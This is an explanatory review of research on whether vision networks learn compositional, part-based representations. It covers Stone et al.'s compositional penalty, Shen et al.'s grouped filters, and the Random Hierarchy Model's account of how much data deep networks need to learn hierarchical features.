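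A unit's measured importance also depends partly on the value the researcher substitutes for its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at 0.

A trained network may also depend on a kind of unit that it didn't need to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units to perform well, and some did better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter for learning in the first few passes through the training data. Removing units from a finished network can't reveal this early role, because it tests only the solution that training reached.

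### Does an object keep its code in new surroundings?

Under one definition of compositionality, a network's representation of an object should stay the same when the object's surroundings change. Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs* with rendered pictures of an airliner and a mug. A VGG network's activations in the airliner's region changed considerably when the mug was nearby, compared with when the airliner appeared alone.

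Their definition of a compositional layer φ is

$$\phi(m\cdot X)=p(m)\cdot\phi(X)$$

where X is the picture and m is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The function p shrinks the mask to the size of the layer's activation maps. The left side gives the activations for the object alone on a blank background. The right side takes the activations for the whole picture and keeps only those in the object's region. If the two are equal, the surroundings have no effect on the object's code.

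This property can't hold for every mask in a useful network. If it held for each pixel separately, no neuron could combine information from neighbouring pixels. Stone and colleagues therefore applied it only to whole objects, which still lets the network combine a wheel with a window inside a car.

To encourage this property, they trained two copies of a network with shared weights. One copy saw the full picture, and the other saw a single object on a blank background. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training added a penalty at several layers:

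$$\lambda_n\,\lVert \phi_{\text{object},n}-m'\cdot\phi_{\text{full},n}\rVert^2$$

Here n is the layer, λ_n is the strength of the penalty, and m′ selects the positions to compare. In the main version, m′ covers everything except the other objects, so the penalty also discourages activity in the background. Limiting m′ to the object lowered accuracy on rendered pictures by 2.9 to 14.7 points, so some of the benefit came from suppressing background activity rather than from keeping the object's code stable.

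With the new penalty, recognition accuracy on rendered objects was 17 to 35 points higher than with the best standard training. Stone and colleagues also tested the penalty on photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They cut objects out of the photographs and pasted them into unrelated ones. The table gives average precision.

| Training | Usual surroundings | New surroundings | Share kept |
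|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.334 | 0.116 | 35% |
| Standard, plus isolated objects and regularisation | 0.389 | 0.144 | 37% |
| With the compositional penalty | 0.660 | 0.256 | 39% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that network was also shown objects in isolation. The compositional penalty raised scores in both kinds of surroundings, but the network still lost about 61% of its score when an object moved to a new scene, compared with 63% without the penalty. The penalty seems to have made the network much better at recognising objects but not much less dependent on their surroundings. Pasting also creates artificial edges, which may account for some of the loss in every row.

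### Training groups of filters to respond together

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained filters to form groups that each respond to one object part or region. No one labelled the parts. The method measures the similarity of filters i and j as s_ij = ρ_ij + 1, where ρ_ij is the correlation between their activation maps across images. It then adds this term to the training loss:

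$$-\left(\frac{W_1}{T_1}+\frac{W_2}{T_2}+\dots+\frac{W_K}{T_K}\right)$$

K is the number of groups. W₁ is the total similarity between the filters within the first group, and T₁ is the total similarity between those filters and all the filters in the layer. The term is lowest when filters resemble others in their own group and differ from the rest. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the filters by spectral clustering.

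Shen and colleagues calculated what share of a filter's active area fell on each labelled part of an animal, and used the entropy of these shares to measure how inconsistently the filter responded. A filter active only on the head scores 0. One with 80% of its active area on the head and 20% on the torso scores 0.50, and one spread evenly over four parts scores 1.39.

Filters in the new networks were more consistent than those in ordinary ones, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy at distinguishing kinds of animal fell from 89.7% to 87.5% in VGG-16 but rose from 91.3% to 91.8% in DenseNet-121. The ordinary networks' filters were barely more consistent than activation maps shuffled between images.

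That result doesn't mean ordinary filters respond at random. Shuffling keeps each map's layout, so if most animals are near the centre, a shuffled map may still overlap the right part. The measure also averages over all filters and uses only a few broad parts, so a filter for eyes and one for fur on the head would both count as head filters.

The training term used by Shen and colleagues encourages filters in a group to respond to almost the whole of the same part, which makes the filters similar. It doesn't require later layers to build objects from these parts, although they call their network compositional. The training method causes filters in a group to co-activate, so their co-activation isn't evidence that they represent different parts.

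### Data with a known hierarchy

With photographs, researchers have to guess which parts a network might use. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by generating data from known rules. In its Random Hierarchy Model, each class produces a short sequence of high-level features, each of those produces a sequence of lower-level features, and so on. The inputs are strings of symbols that stand in for images.

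Here is a small invented example with two classes, two levels of rules and two features in each sequence:

- Class 1 produces PQ or RP, and class 2 produces QR or PR.
- P produces ab or ca.
- Q produces bb or ac.
- R produces cb or aa.

To generate an input for class 1, we might choose PQ, then ab for P and ac for Q, which gives "abac". Replacing ab with ca gives "caac", which belongs to the same class. Cagnetta and colleagues call interchangeable sequences such as ab and ca synonyms. In a photograph, two styles of wheel could be synonyms.

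A network could solve the task by recognising that ab and ca both mean P, then learning which pairs of high-level features belong to each class. It doesn't need labels for P, Q or R, because the classes provide clues. If all the choices are equally likely, the first two symbols relate to class 1 as follows.

| First two symbols | Hidden feature | Share of inputs in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | P | 50% |
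| bb or ac | Q | 0% |
| cb or aa | R | 100% |

Synonyms have the same share because they come from the same hidden feature. With enough examples, a network can therefore identify synonyms by how often they occur with each class.

### How much data a deep network needs

The full model has n_c classes, L levels of rules and m synonyms for each feature. Each sequence has s features from a vocabulary of v. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and recorded how many examples they needed to reduce their error to a tenth of the error from guessing. The number was approximately

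$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L$$

With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and s = 2, the network needs 4,096 examples. If the vocabulary also has eight features, that is about 0.02% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. In experiments with two-level data, networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length.

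The formula follows from how many examples it takes to identify synonyms. Within a class, m^L sequences of choices lead to mv possible patches at a given position, so each patch comes from about m^L/(mv) of those sequences. Random differences between patches are therefore about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2) times the average. In a training set of P examples, each combination of class and patch appears about P/(n_c m v) times, so sampling error is about (P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c m^L, and with fewer examples, sampling error hides the pattern.

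Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing rules for which no single patch carried any information about the class. In many cases, deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. The data still had a hierarchy, but the networks could not learn it without correlations between patches and classes.

### What the layers learned

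To see whether a layer treats synonyms alike, Cagnetta and colleagues measured its sensitivity to replacing them:

$$S_{k,l}=\frac{\langle\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(P_l x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(y)\rVert^2\rangle}$$

Here f_k(x) is the output of layer k for input x, and P_l x is the same input with its level-l sequences replaced by synonyms. The input y is another random example, and the angle brackets denote averages. A value of 0 means the replacement doesn't change the layer's output, and 1 means it changes the output as much as switching to another input does.

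In trained networks, the second layer became insensitive to synonyms at the lowest level, the third to those at the next level, and so on. This matches the usual description of deep networks. This insensitivity appeared at about the same number of training examples at which the error fell. Fully connected networks with enough layers needed a similar amount of data, so convolution isn't essential for learning this hierarchy.

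*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi, 2025) found that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do on such tasks, because local connections and weight sharing match how the rules generate the data. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a substitute for the rules at its level from inputs and class labels alone. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks trained layer by layer, but assumes a very large number of detailed labels.

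### How far this applies to photographs

These results show that deep convolutional networks can learn to combine parts when the task requires it, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, where the class depends on the whole input. Classifying photographs may not require combining parts, since BagNet could classify most ImageNet photographs by adding up evidence from small patches.

The model also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that the model's structure is regular and its rules are unambiguous. In a photograph, a dark circle could be a wheel, a camera lens or a pupil. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes that all rules at a given level are equally likely, so no valid input is rarer than another. Parts of real objects can also move, overlap or hide one another.

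Correlations also mean something different in photographs than in artificial data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on locality and compositionality, describes how the model's hierarchy creates correlations between positions in the input. All the correlations in this artificial data come from its rules. Photographs of dogs can also contain grass, and a network that learns from correlations with class labels can learn to use the grass just as it uses the dog's legs.

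Cagnetta and colleagues compared their formula with results for CIFAR-10. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, similar to what modern networks need. But nobody knows the right number of levels or synonyms for photographs. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the prediction would be about 500,000, so the agreement is weak evidence that CIFAR-10 has this structure.

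Researchers could run a more direct test on photographs by replacing a car's wheels with wheels of another style and measuring how much each layer's activations change. For comparison, they could replace the wheels with other round objects, and they could paste the original wheels back in to measure the effect of the editing itself. If a layer detects wheels in general, its response should change much less for a new style of wheel than for another round object. To find out whether the car detector uses that response, researchers would then need to suppress the response and see whether the detector becomes less active.
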